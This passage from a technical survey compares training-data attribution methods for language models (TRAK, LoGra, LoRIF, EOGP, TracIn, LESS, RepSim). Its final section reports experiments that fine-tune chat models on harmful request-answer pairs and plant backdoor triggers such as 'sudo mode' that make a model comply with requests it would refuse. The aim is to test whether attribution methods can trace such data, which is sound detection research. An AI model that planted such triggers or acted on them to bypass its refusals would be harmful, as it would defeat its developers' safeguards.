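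On an image classifier and a BERT text classifier, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as accurately as datamodels did, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. But the averaging in step 5 needs several trained models, so someone with one fine-tuned model would have to fine-tune more, and the average would partly reflect those other models.

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse the error from each approximation by comparing a training example's score for an identical query, which should be large, with its score for an unrelated query, which should be small. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds an error of the same order as the influence itself, which makes individual scores inaccurate, but large influences still stand out from small ones. Projection is more dangerous because it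 shrinks large scores more than small ones. Reducing d parameters to k numbers multiplies the large scores by about k/d and the small ones by about √(k/d). If k is a quarter of d, the large scores fall to a quarter and the small ones to a half, so the ratio between them halves.

Tong and colleagues tested this on a three-class model with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the scores for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 for TRAK's scores before projection. It fell to 1.11 with 100 projected dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. These results suggest that TRAK is better at finding the few most influential examples than at ranking all of them, though it can fail to find those few if the projection has too few dimensions.

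The main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, but the adapters above have 8.4 million parameters, with only 100,000 training examples. Since 100,000 gradients span at most 100,000 dimensions, k/n may matter more than k/d here. Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of this case.

### Projecting each layer from both sides

The random matrix can also be difficult to store. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* puts its size at 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters whose gradients are projected to about 4,000 dimensions. Software can generate the random numbers as needed, but multiplying by them usually takes more computation than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

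The paper's own method, LoGra, avoids this by using the form of a layer's gradient, D = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ. It projects the inputs aₜ and the output gradients δₜ separately:

PₒDPᵢᵀ = Σₜ (Pₒδₜ)(Pᵢaₜ)ᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, if Pᵢ and Pₒ each have 64 rows, the compressed gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 69 billion for a single unstructured projection matrix. LoGra also avoids forming D, which has 16.8 million entries.

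LoGra's structure resembles LoRA because it adds a similar side branch to each layer:

W = W0 + PₒᵀCPᵢ

Pᵢ and Pₒ take the places of LoRA's A and B, with a small extra matrix C between them. C is zero, so the branch does not change the model's output. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to C, which by the chain rule is the projected gradient PₒDPᵢᵀ. LoRA trains its added matrices, but LoGra uses the gradient of C without ever updating C. The same method works for a model that already has adapters, since A and B are linear layers. One side of a rank-8 adapter matrix has only 8 dimensions, so only the other side needs projecting.

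The projections can be random or use the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. Most of the speed-up presumably comes from reusing stored gradients, which EK-FAC would recompute for each new batch of queries.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues designed to trace facts back to pretraining text, also projects each layer from both sides. It first divides each gradient entry by the square root of the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, so that parameters with consistently large gradients do not dominate. After projection, it multiplies the vector by R^(−1/2), where R is the second-moment matrix of the projected gradients, and scales the result to length one. The score is the dot product of the resulting vectors for the query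 and the training example. Without the scaling to length one, this would be an influence score with R as the curvature. Like RelatIF, that scaling keeps examples with very large gradients from dominating, but it also removes real differences in how much examples matter.

### Storing more directions in fewer bytes

LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, compresses LoGra's projected gradients further by storing each layer's gradient as a product uvᵀ of two thin matrices, usually of rank 1. At rank 1, a 64 by 64 gradient takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The saving is smaller for an adapter, because an 8 by 4,096 gradient shrinks only about 8 times.

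With less space per gradient, LoRIF can use larger projections, but the curvature matrix then becomes too big to store. LoRIF therefore computes only its r steepest directions and treats the rest as flat:

(1/λ)·[q·g − Σᵢ (hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ))·qᵢgᵢ]

The sum runs over the r directions, with curvatures hᵢ and gradient components qᵢ and gᵢ. If r is zero, the formula is a gradient dot product. It resembles DataInf's formula, but it can cut the weight by half or more in all r directions instead of just one.

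Li and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences. They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, training five models on each. The table gives storage in GiB (1 GiB is 1.07 gigabytes) and the time to score 487 queries.

| Method | Fraction of gradient length kept | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | all | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
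| Dot product | 1/64 | 0.058 | 575 | 210 s |
| TrackStar | 1/64 | 0.262 | 575 | 241 s |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 0.214 | 144 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 0.207 | 17 | 26 s |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 0.137 | 36 | 16 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 0.139 | 4.1 | 2.9 s |

For LoRIF, the fraction describes the projection before low-rank storage. EK-FAC needs little storage because it keeps only curvature statistics, but it takes 20 hours because it recomputes the training gradients. At similar accuracy, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage. TrackStar's lower LDS may be partly due to its unit-length scaling, since the LDS adds up attribution scores and so depends on their relative sizes.

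The rank-1 approximation captures only 30% to 38% of the squared length of GPT-2's projected gradients. With projection to a sixteenth of the length and r = 4,096, storing the projected gradients at rank 1 instead of in full reduced the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207.

Li and colleagues also ran a direct leave-one-out test on 1,024 training sequences. They removed 50 of them one at a time and repeated the training with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

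Retraining was infeasible for OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples, so the test was to take one training step on the eight top-ranked examples for each query and measure how much the probability of the query's answer rose. LoGra's examples raised it by 0.55% with 1,639 GiB of storage, and LoRIF's raised it by 0.99% with 647 GiB. The effect of one step is much easier to predict than that of retraining, although on GPT-2 this measure closely tracked the LDS across the gradient methods. Building the store on one H200 GPU took 68 hours for LoGra and 72 for LoRIF, nearly all of it spent computing gradients, which compression does not speed up.

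*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026) presents EOGP, a method that stores compressed gradients using one bit per number. EOGP first multiplies each gradient by (H + λI)^(−1/2), using EK-FAC for the curvature H, so that influence becomes an ordinary dot product. It then keeps the steepest EK-FAC directions and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the k directions within them that capture most of the training gradients. The paper proves that, among all linear summaries with k numbers, an exact version of this choice minimises the worst-case error over future queries of limited size.

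For each layer, EOGP then stores only the signs of the k numbers and their average absolute value. For example, (0.9, −1.1, 1.0, −0.6) becomes the signs (+, −, +, −) and the scale 0.9. EOGP does not round the query. For a query of (2, 1, 1, 0), the exact score is 1.7 and the compressed score is 0.9 × (2 − 1 + 1) = 1.8. Sixteen signs fit in the space of one 16-bit number, so EOGP can cover many more directions with the same storage.

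Rounding probably works here because applying the curvature first makes the numbers more similar in size. On GPT-2, the one-bit scores had a median correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 with the unrounded ones. Rounding randomly projected LoGra vectors the same way gave a correlation of 0.60 at the smallest storage size and 0.09 at the largest.

The paper plots its LDS results without listing the values. EOGP at 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than every other compression method, including LoGra and LoRIF, at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, whose gradients take 162 megabytes each. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the paper measured only agreement with EK-FAC's rankings. On GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across methods and settings, but this test can't detect EK-FAC's own errors.

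On a B200 GPU, EOGP took 0.10 seconds per example to build the store for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.13 for LoGra. At that rate, EOGP would take about 2.8 hours for 100,000 examples. With 2,048 signs per layer, each example takes 116 kilobytes on the 32-billion-parameter model instead of 62 gigabytes. But the PCA matrices, which all examples share, take another 481 gigabytes, about 40 times as much as the compressed gradients of 100,000 examples. The adapters in the storage example would need less space, with 6.6 gigabytes for the signs and scales and about 34 gigabytes for the PCA matrices.

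### Smaller models with similar gradients

Computing the gradients still requires a backward pass through the model for every training example. A smaller proxy model reduces this computation, if its gradients rank the examples similarly. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a proxy from the model itself. Ordinary low-rank compression approximates each weight matrix as closely as possible. In a small synthetic test, it preserved the loss fairly well but lost the influence ranking much sooner. The paper's method, IProX, instead gives more weight to errors in directions where the layer's inputs and output gradients are typically large. It then trains the proxy to match the original model's gradients and outputs.

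For selecting data to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a 1.5-billion-parameter IProX proxy gave better average results than the standard 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On Llama-3.2, IProX needed less than half the computation of the full 3-billion-parameter model.

Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, minimise the same weighted error but set individual weights to zero instead of lowering the rank. They removed half the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, used the pruned model to choose 5% of an instruction dataset, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original on that 5%. The fine-tuned model scored 49.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 49.5% when the full model chose the data and 47.2% when a model pruned without regard to gradients chose it. However, the two pruned models' choices overlapped with the full model's by similar amounts, 54% with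 gradient-aware pruning and 52% without. The accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that gradient-aware pruning preserved influence much better.

A more direct measure is the cosine between the gradients of the pruned and full models, which averaged 0.51 for Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights removed. A proxy therefore adds a sizeable error to any error from projection. Using a proxy makes most sense for very large datasets, since processing 5,900 examples with a 7-billion-parameter model takes only about ten minutes at the speed measured for EOGP.

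### Whether compression loses the flat directions

The main objection to compression is that many methods, including EOGP and LoGra's eigenvector option, keep the steep directions and discard the flat ones first. The ASTRA experiments found that leaving out the flat directions lowers the LDS.

Li and colleagues and *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* give similar replies. When the curvature matrix is computed from the training gradients, a direction is flat because those gradients have small components along it. If the query's gradient is similar, it and a training gradient each have a component of about √h in a direction with curvature h. The product of these components, weighted by 1/(h + λ), adds about h/(h + λ) to the score, which is close to zero in the flattest directions.

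The argument depends on the damping, and at the usual setting it applies to fewer directions than it seems to. Li and colleagues ran LoGra with the damping λ set to a tenth of the mean curvature. In GPT-2's projected gradients, the steeper half of the directions held about 80% of the total curvature. The other half therefore averaged about 0.4 times the mean curvature, or four times λ. A direction with that curvature still makes 80% of its undamped contribution, so dropping the flatter half would do some harm.

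On GPT-2, accuracy rises steadily as projection keeps more of the gradient. LoGra's LDS was 0.137 at 1/1,024 of the full gradient length and 0.312 at 1/64. When Li and colleagues kept 1/16 without low-rank storage and used 16,384 curvature directions, the LDS reached 0.388, almost the same as EK-FAC's 0.394. Random projection blurs steep and flat directions alike, so these results don't show which directions matter. But EOGP discards flat directions on purpose, and on GPT-2 it beat the other compression methods at the same storage size. At the larger storage sizes, it did so even when every method used 16-bit numbers. When storage is limited, the flat directions are therefore probably the right ones to discard.

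None of these GPT-2 tests used LoRA. An adapter's gradient has already passed through the filters AᵀA and BBᵀ, so it may have less redundancy left, and compressing it to a sixteenth of its length may not preserve as much information. LoRA users also have less need to compress so heavily, since storing gradients for 100,000 examples at even a sixteenth of the full length takes only 105 gigabytes.

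## The case for gradient dot products without curvature

The simplest way to use stored training gradients is to skip curvature and rank examples by the dot product of their gradients with the query's gradient. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2, this did much worse than the methods with curvature. Such first-order scores are still common in work on choosing fine-tuning data. Besides being easy to compute, a dot product estimates the effect of a step that training could take, whereas the classical influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, which may never happen.

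### Adding up the effects of training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that attributes changes in the query's loss during training to individual training examples. Suppose each step trains on one example. An example's score is then the total reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that used it. If these changes are measured exactly, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total reduction in the query's loss during training.

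Exact measurement would mean knowing the query before training starts, so TracIn approximates each change. A step of gradient descent with learning rate ηₜ changes the parameters by −ηₜg. To first order, the query's loss then falls by

ℓ(z′; θₜ) − ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁) ≈ −q·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) = ηₜ·q·g

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 3, with a query loss of ½θ² and a training loss of ½(θ − 1)². The gradients are 3 and 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the predicted fall in query loss is 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. The training step moves θ to 2.8, which lowers the query loss from 4.5 to 3.92, a fall of 0.58. The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

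When a step uses a batch of b examples, each gets credit ηₜ·q·g/b. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small handwritten-digit classifier, using 100 test images. The predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

Replaying every step takes too much computation for a long run, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ·q(θᵢ)·g(θᵢ)

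This assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. Grad-Dot, which usually uses the final model, gives the same ranking as TracIn with that single checkpoint, because the learning rate multiplies every score equally. Pruthi and colleagues warn that using only the final model could give noisy results, because gradients are tiny after training converges. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did.

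TracIn also omits how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes this as skipping the "Hessian transport". In a direction with curvature h, each later step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the earlier step by about 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.2, only 11% of the displacement remains after ten steps, but TracIn still gives the example full credit.

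Pruthi and colleagues argue for TracIn by pointing to a different weakness of leave-one-out scores. If a dataset contains two copies of an important example, deleting one has almost no effect, so both copies get low scores. TracIn can give them credit, although Guu and colleagues note that its exact form tends to give more to whichever copy came first in training.

Pruthi and colleagues' main comparison with influence functions used the image dataset CIFAR-10. They changed 10% of the training labels and ranked the images by self-influence, using only the network's last layer for both methods. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking held more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top fifth of the influence-function ranking held less than half. But self-influence treats each example as its own query, so q·g is the squared length of that example's gradient. The test therefore shows that mislabelled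 images have long gradients, but it doesn't show that dot products can match a query with the right training examples.

### Selecting instruction data with LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to language models fine-tuned with LoRA and the Adam optimiser. Their aim was to find the 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples that would best prepare a model for a target task, given only a few examples of that task. LESS works as follows:

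1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's LoRA gradient, convert it into the update Adam would make, and randomly project the update to 8,192 numbers.
3. Average the projected gradients of the target examples within each subtask, and take the cosine between this average and every candidate's update.
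4. Add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. A candidate's score is its highest total for any subtask, and the top 5% become the training set.

The warm-up in step 1 provides checkpoints before any data has been selected. Otherwise the method would be circular, because TracIn's scores depend on checkpoints from training on the selected data, and the selection depends on those scores. Without the warm-up, selecting data with gradients from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B model barely improved on random selection, with an average benchmark score of 46.2 versus 46.0. The full procedure scored 49.3.

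The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on MMLU, on TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in several languages, and on BIG-Bench Hard.

| Target task | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

Xia and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Across the three models and three tasks, training on 5% of the data, chosen with the model's own gradients, beat training on the full pool in five of nine cases. This is evidence that first-order scores are useful for selecting data, but it doesn't show that curvature is unnecessary, because none of the alternatives they tested was an influence function.

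Later work supports the scores more clearly than it supports the benchmark gains. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) sorted a pool into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. When similarity was measured with LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest. Similarity measured with the model's hidden states or with sentence embeddings was weakly or inconsistently related to the loss. This is good evidence for the first-order view, because the scores are derived as predictions of loss.

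Benchmark scores improved less reliably than loss. In the closest group, sentence embeddings gave better benchmark results than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues trained on between 500 and 10,000 examples, LESS gradients did best on three of the five tasks, but random selection often matched them at the larger sizes. With a different pool, the two simpler measures matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks. Developers can therefore rely on these scores more for explaining a model's loss on an answer than for improving its benchmark results.

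The full gradient may not be necessary. *LESSER* (2026) uses only the gradient of the output layer. Higher similarity between these gradients was associated with a larger drop in query loss in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, though the relationship was somewhat weaker than with LESS.

### The plain inner product

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, defend an even simpler score. They sum the final model's gradients over a validation set and take the inner product of this sum with each training gradient. This is Grad-Dot with the whole validation set as the query.

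Yang and colleagues begin with the problem of choosing λ, the damping added to a deep network's Hessian so that it can be inverted. A small λ may not be enough, and a large one gives the inner product anyway. Between these extremes, the approximate inverse can be numerically unstable, with an error that is hard to measure. The inner product needs neither λ nor solver settings. Yang and colleagues accept that it may get the size of an influence wrong, but say it reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms, which is often all that someone cleaning a dataset needs.

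Two small artificial datasets illustrate this. For a logistic regression on 150 points with two features, inner products and influence scores agreed almost perfectly. For a three-layer network on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, inner products clearly separated the mislabelled points from the rest, but influence scores did not.

The main experiment used three versions of CIFAR-10 with different rates of human labelling errors, CIFAR-100, and a dataset of animal photographs. Yang and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-34. Then, for each method, they removed the 5% of images it rated most harmful and retrained the classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over the five datasets and the results for two other architectures on three of them.

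| Method | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 80.90 | 68.87 | 60.91 |
| Inner product | 82.27 | 69.28 | 61.55 |
| LiSSA | 82.05 | 69.07 | 61.58 |
| DataInf | 81.78 | 69.13 | 61.35 |
| EK-FAC | 81.26 | 68.85 | 61.65 |
| TracIn | 80.07 | 68.66 | 60.78 |

On this evidence, the inner product is about as good as the second-order scores, but not clearly better. It leads LiSSA on ResNet-34, but would fall slightly behind without CIFAR-100. Averaging the inner product over five copies of the model with random dropout helped more, raising the ResNet-34 result to 82.93.

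However, the experiment can't settle whether curvature helps trace a particular answer to training data, because gradient length alone seems to be enough to find many bad labels. Ranking images by self-influence at the final checkpoint, which depends only on the length of each image's gradient, gave 82.45 on ResNet-34, slightly better than the inner product, and needed no validation set.

Removing examples based on their TracIn scores did worse than removing nothing on all three architectures. Yang and colleagues suggest that an example's influence changes during training and that scores from different checkpoints cancel out. But in the LESS experiments with LoRA, Xia and colleagues found that using more checkpoints helped, with an average benchmark score of 49.3 for four checkpoints and 47.8 for one. The difference may come from the training runs, since Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34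 for 100 epochs with a high initial learning rate, while the LESS checkpoints come from a short fine-tuning run and are probably more alike. The LESS result is more relevant to someone with a LoRA-tuned model.

The inner product's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report 0.03 seconds for the inner product, 7.67 seconds for LiSSA and 22.54 seconds for EK-FAC. These times exclude computing the gradients, which took about 65 seconds. If every method needs those gradients, EK-FAC takes only about 35% longer in total than the inner product. In LESS, computing the gradients takes 48 hours on an A100 GPU, while selecting the data takes less than a minute.

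Computing first-order scores during training can save more work. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes methods that compute the dot products without forming each example's gradient separately. This is possible because a linear layer's weight gradient for a single token is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (δ·δ′)(a·a′). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

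Yang and colleagues also note that their method can fail when the model is far from converged, because its gradients may be too noisy or unstable to indicate which examples will help.

### What cosine similarity repairs

The dot product of two gradients grows in magnitude with their lengths. Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples, which tend to have long gradients, scored strongly for many different queries, so they filtered these examples out before looking for patterns in the rankings.

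In instruction data, answer length causes a similar problem. LESS averages the loss over an answer's tokens, which cancels some of the variation between the tokens' gradients, so longer answers have smaller gradients. With dot products, LESS chose answers averaging 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 in a random sample, and its average benchmark score was 45.7, slightly below that of random selection. Cosine similarity raised the score to 49.3. If the loss were summed over tokens instead, the bias would probably favour long answers.

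A small example shows which errors cosine similarity can fix. Suppose a model has two parameters. The first controls something all the training examples share, such as their answer style, and the second controls the content of the query's answer. The curvature is 9 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (3, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Undamped influence |
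|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Shared style only | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Outlier | (9, −8) | 19 | 0.50 | −5.00 |

The dot product ranks the outlier first because its gradient is so long. Cosine similarity moves it to last place, but keeps the style-only example ahead of the one with similar content. Scaling a gradient doesn't change its direction, so it can't reduce the part that comes from the shared style relative to the rest. The influence score does reduce that part, which puts the example with similar content first. It also gives the outlier a negative score, so the dot product has the wrong sign for that example.

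Curvature doesn't remove the effect of gradient length, though. If the style-only gradient were twice as long, its influence would be 2.00 and it would rank first. Long gradients therefore need a different correction from shared directions.

Real gradients seem to have strong directions of this kind. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. They then measured the noise-corrected cosine similarity between gradients in eight language models. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in similar formats, but about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

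The data LESS chose also tends to match the answer format of the target task. Examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the whole pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BIG-Bench Hard, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the one for TyDiQA. Xia and colleagues had concluded from examples that LESS selects data for the reasoning a task requires rather than for surface features. Kim and colleagues' controlled comparison is stronger evidence, and it suggests that LESS selects for format.

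A score that follows format can be correct, since training on multiple-choice questions may well lower the loss on other multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark results. But the format is a distraction when the goal is to find where a model learned a particular claim. Kim and colleagues did not test whether curvature would help. It might, since inverse curvature reduced the similarity between unrelated sentences in Klochkov and Liu's paraphrase test.

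### Adam scaling as a form of curvature

LESS is usually called a first-order method, but its use of Adam brings in a rough curvature correction. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and changes the parameter by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant. Leaving aside the momentum in m, the fall in the query's loss after one step on an example is proportional to

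Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ/(√vⱼ + ε)

where j runs over the parameters. The damped influence function has the same form, Σₖ qₖgₖ/(hₖ + λ), except that k runs over the eigenvectors of the Hessian. In both sums, the denominator reduces the weight of directions where training gradients tend to be large or the loss is steep. A matrix that rescales gradients in this way is called a preconditioner, and Adam's is diagonal because it treats each parameter separately.

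With one example per batch, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, approximates the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Adam divides by the square root of v, so it corrects less than an influence function does. If one parameter's squared gradients are typically 100 times as large as another's, a dot product weights the two equally. Adam gives the first a tenth of the second's weight, and an influence function with a diagonal Fisher gives it a hundredth. TrackStar applies this kind of square-root scaling to both gradients, so their product contains the full factor of 1/v.

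In the two-parameter example, Adam would divide the gradient's two coordinates by about 3 and 1. The dot products with the scaled gradients are 2 for similar content, 3 for shared style and 1 for the outlier. Adam scaling therefore puts the outlier last without cosine similarity, but it is too weak to put the example with similar content first.

A diagonal preconditioner also misses any shared direction spread evenly over several parameters. Suppose the training gradients are (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). They vary mostly along (1, 1), but the average squared gradient is 5 for both parameters. Adam therefore divides both by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, while the full Fisher has a curvature of 8 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1).

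How much the scaling matters depends on the task. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.99 between its Adam-aware scores and examples' true marginal contributions, compared with about 0.11 for scores that assume plain gradient descent. Xia and colleagues found a much smaller difference for data selection, where the average benchmark score after a warm-up on the whole pool was 50.5 with Adam scaling and 49.7 without it. Attributing one answer to a handful of examples requires accurate scores for individual examples, but choosing a useful 5% of a large pool probably doesn't.

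Other optimisers need other corrections. *OptiSelect* (2026) argues that each optimiser leads to its own measure of influence, and that the differences are large enough to affect which optimisers benefit from data selection. The scaling also has to come before any random projection, because projection mixes the parameters. A developer who stores only projected raw gradients can't apply Adam's scaling to them exactly afterwards, and so needs to save the optimiser's running averages with each checkpoint.

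## The case that influence scores fail on large language models

Adam scaling, cosine similarity and inverse curvature all adjust a comparison between two gradients. Some researchers doubt that any such comparison can reliably trace a large language model's behaviour to its training data.

The claim that influence scores fail could mean that they rank irrelevant examples above relevant ones, that they predict the results of retraining badly, or that acting on them does little to change the model. These are separate claims. A search for similar text can find relevant examples without predicting the results of retraining. A score can predict those results well but be useless for changing the model if removing even the top-ranked examples has only a tiny effect.

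### Finding harmful data, classes and backdoors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind LoRIF) ran the most direct sceptical test in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024; published in Findings of EMNLP 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. They scored the training examples with gradient dot products, DataInf and LiSSA, and compared these methods with RepSim, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each one matches its representation of the query. RepSim uses the final layer's vector at the last token, so it needs a forward pass but no gradients.

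In one task, the training data mixed 20 harmful request-answer pairs with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the 20 harmful pairs alone raised the success rate of unseen harmful requests from 0.24% to 91%, and fine-tuning on a mixture with harmless pairs gave almost the same rate. A good method should therefore rank the 20 harmful pairs as the most influential for a harmful answer.

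Another task used Kwon and colleagues' sentence transformations and maths problems, along with sentences that each expressed one of five emotions. Training examples counted as correct if they came from the query's class. For the last task, Li and colleagues planted backdoors, trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Training examples counted as correct if they had the same trigger as the query.

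If there are k correct examples to find, the table gives the percentage of correct ones among the k ranked highest. Each cell shows Llama-2 first and Mistral second. The chance column gives the score for a random ranking, assuming that backdoor prompts without a trigger form one more group of equal size.

| Task | Chance | Dot product | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 | 50 | 65.4 / 52.1 | 58.8 / 42.5 | 97.9 / 98.4 |
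| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 25 | 32.8 / 26.9 | 24.0 / 28.2 | 49.7 / 47.9 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 8 | 13.4 / 10.7 | 13.6 / 10.1 | 51.3 / 16.1 |
| Emotions | 20 | 23.3 / 26.1 | 27.5 / 25.1 | 48.0 / 72.9 |
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 12.6 / 28.2 | 24.4 / 21.1 | 98.3 / 98.8 |
| Maths problems | 10 | 85.1 / 74.9 | 85.2 / 68.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 50 | 73.0 / 73.3 | 76.0 / 78.9 | 99.9 / 98.3 |
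| Backdoor, five triggers | 17 | 24.8 / 19.2 | 26.9 / 18.4 | 91.3 / 88.9 |

The gradient methods did well on the maths problems and fairly well with a single trigger, but elsewhere they were often close to chance. RepSim beat them in every row, and its top-ranked example was correct at least 88% of the time in every test. But in Mistral's largest mixture, only 16% of RepSim's top 20 examples were harmful.

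In Llama-2's largest mixture, the dot product's top-ranked example was harmful only 0.1% of the time. A random choice would be harmful 8% of the time, so the ranking systematically favored harmless examples. A likely cause is a harmless example with a very long gradient. Cosine similarity might have fixed this, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

### Whether the labels pick out the right examples

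These tests assume that the training examples with the most influence on an answer share its label. The assumption is reasonable for the harmful data, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the success rate of harmful requests below 0.5%. It is less safe for the backdoors. In the paper's illustration, the same harmful request appears with each of the five triggers, and the answers are nearly identical after their opening words. Most of the loss on such an answer comes from the shared text, so a training example with a different trigger might lower the loss almost as much as one with the same trigger, yet the test would count that example as an error.

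RepSim has no built-in connection to the effect of training. If it uses the representation at the end of the prompt, two examples with the same prompt and opposite answers get the same score, although training on one would lower the query's loss and training on the other would probably raise it. In Nayak and colleagues' tests, similarity between hidden states predicted the loss after training much less reliably than LESS gradients did. RepSim is a strong alternative for finding relevant examples, but there is less reason to trust it to predict the effect of retraining.

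Li and colleagues retrained models on the examples each method selected. On the emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's selections gave more accurate models than the gradient methods' selections. On the maths problems, every method's selection did about as well as the full dataset. These results support using RepSim to select data, but they don't test whether any score predicts a particular example's effect.

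The results for the gradient methods also conflict with earlier ones on the same data. In Kwon and colleagues' test, dot products did almost perfectly on the sentence transformations and badly on the maths problems. Li and colleagues found roughly the reverse. They suggest that DataInf's reported success on the maths problems came from matching gradients rather than from accurate curvature, but then dot products would have succeeded in the same test. How well dot products work seems to depend heavily on the model and the fine-tuning run, so neither result is a good guide for other developers.

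### Error in the inverse-curvature product

Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to unavoidable errors in multiplying by the inverse Hessian. Their estimators were crude. They ran LiSSA for only ten steps, far fewer than Klochkov and Liu recommend for models of this size. On the measure in the table, LiSSA's results were within one percentage point of the dot product's in 17 of 18 comparisons. DataInf can also stay close to a dot product. The study therefore mostly tests first-order scores and does not show how well EK-FAC would have done.

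According to the theorem offered in support, when the rank of the Hessian H is far below the number of parameters, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². If so, even an exact influence function would rank examples like a gradient dot product, and a better solver would not help.

But low rank is not enough to guarantee this. The proof expands the inverse as the series

(1/λ)·(I − H/λ + H²/λ² − …)

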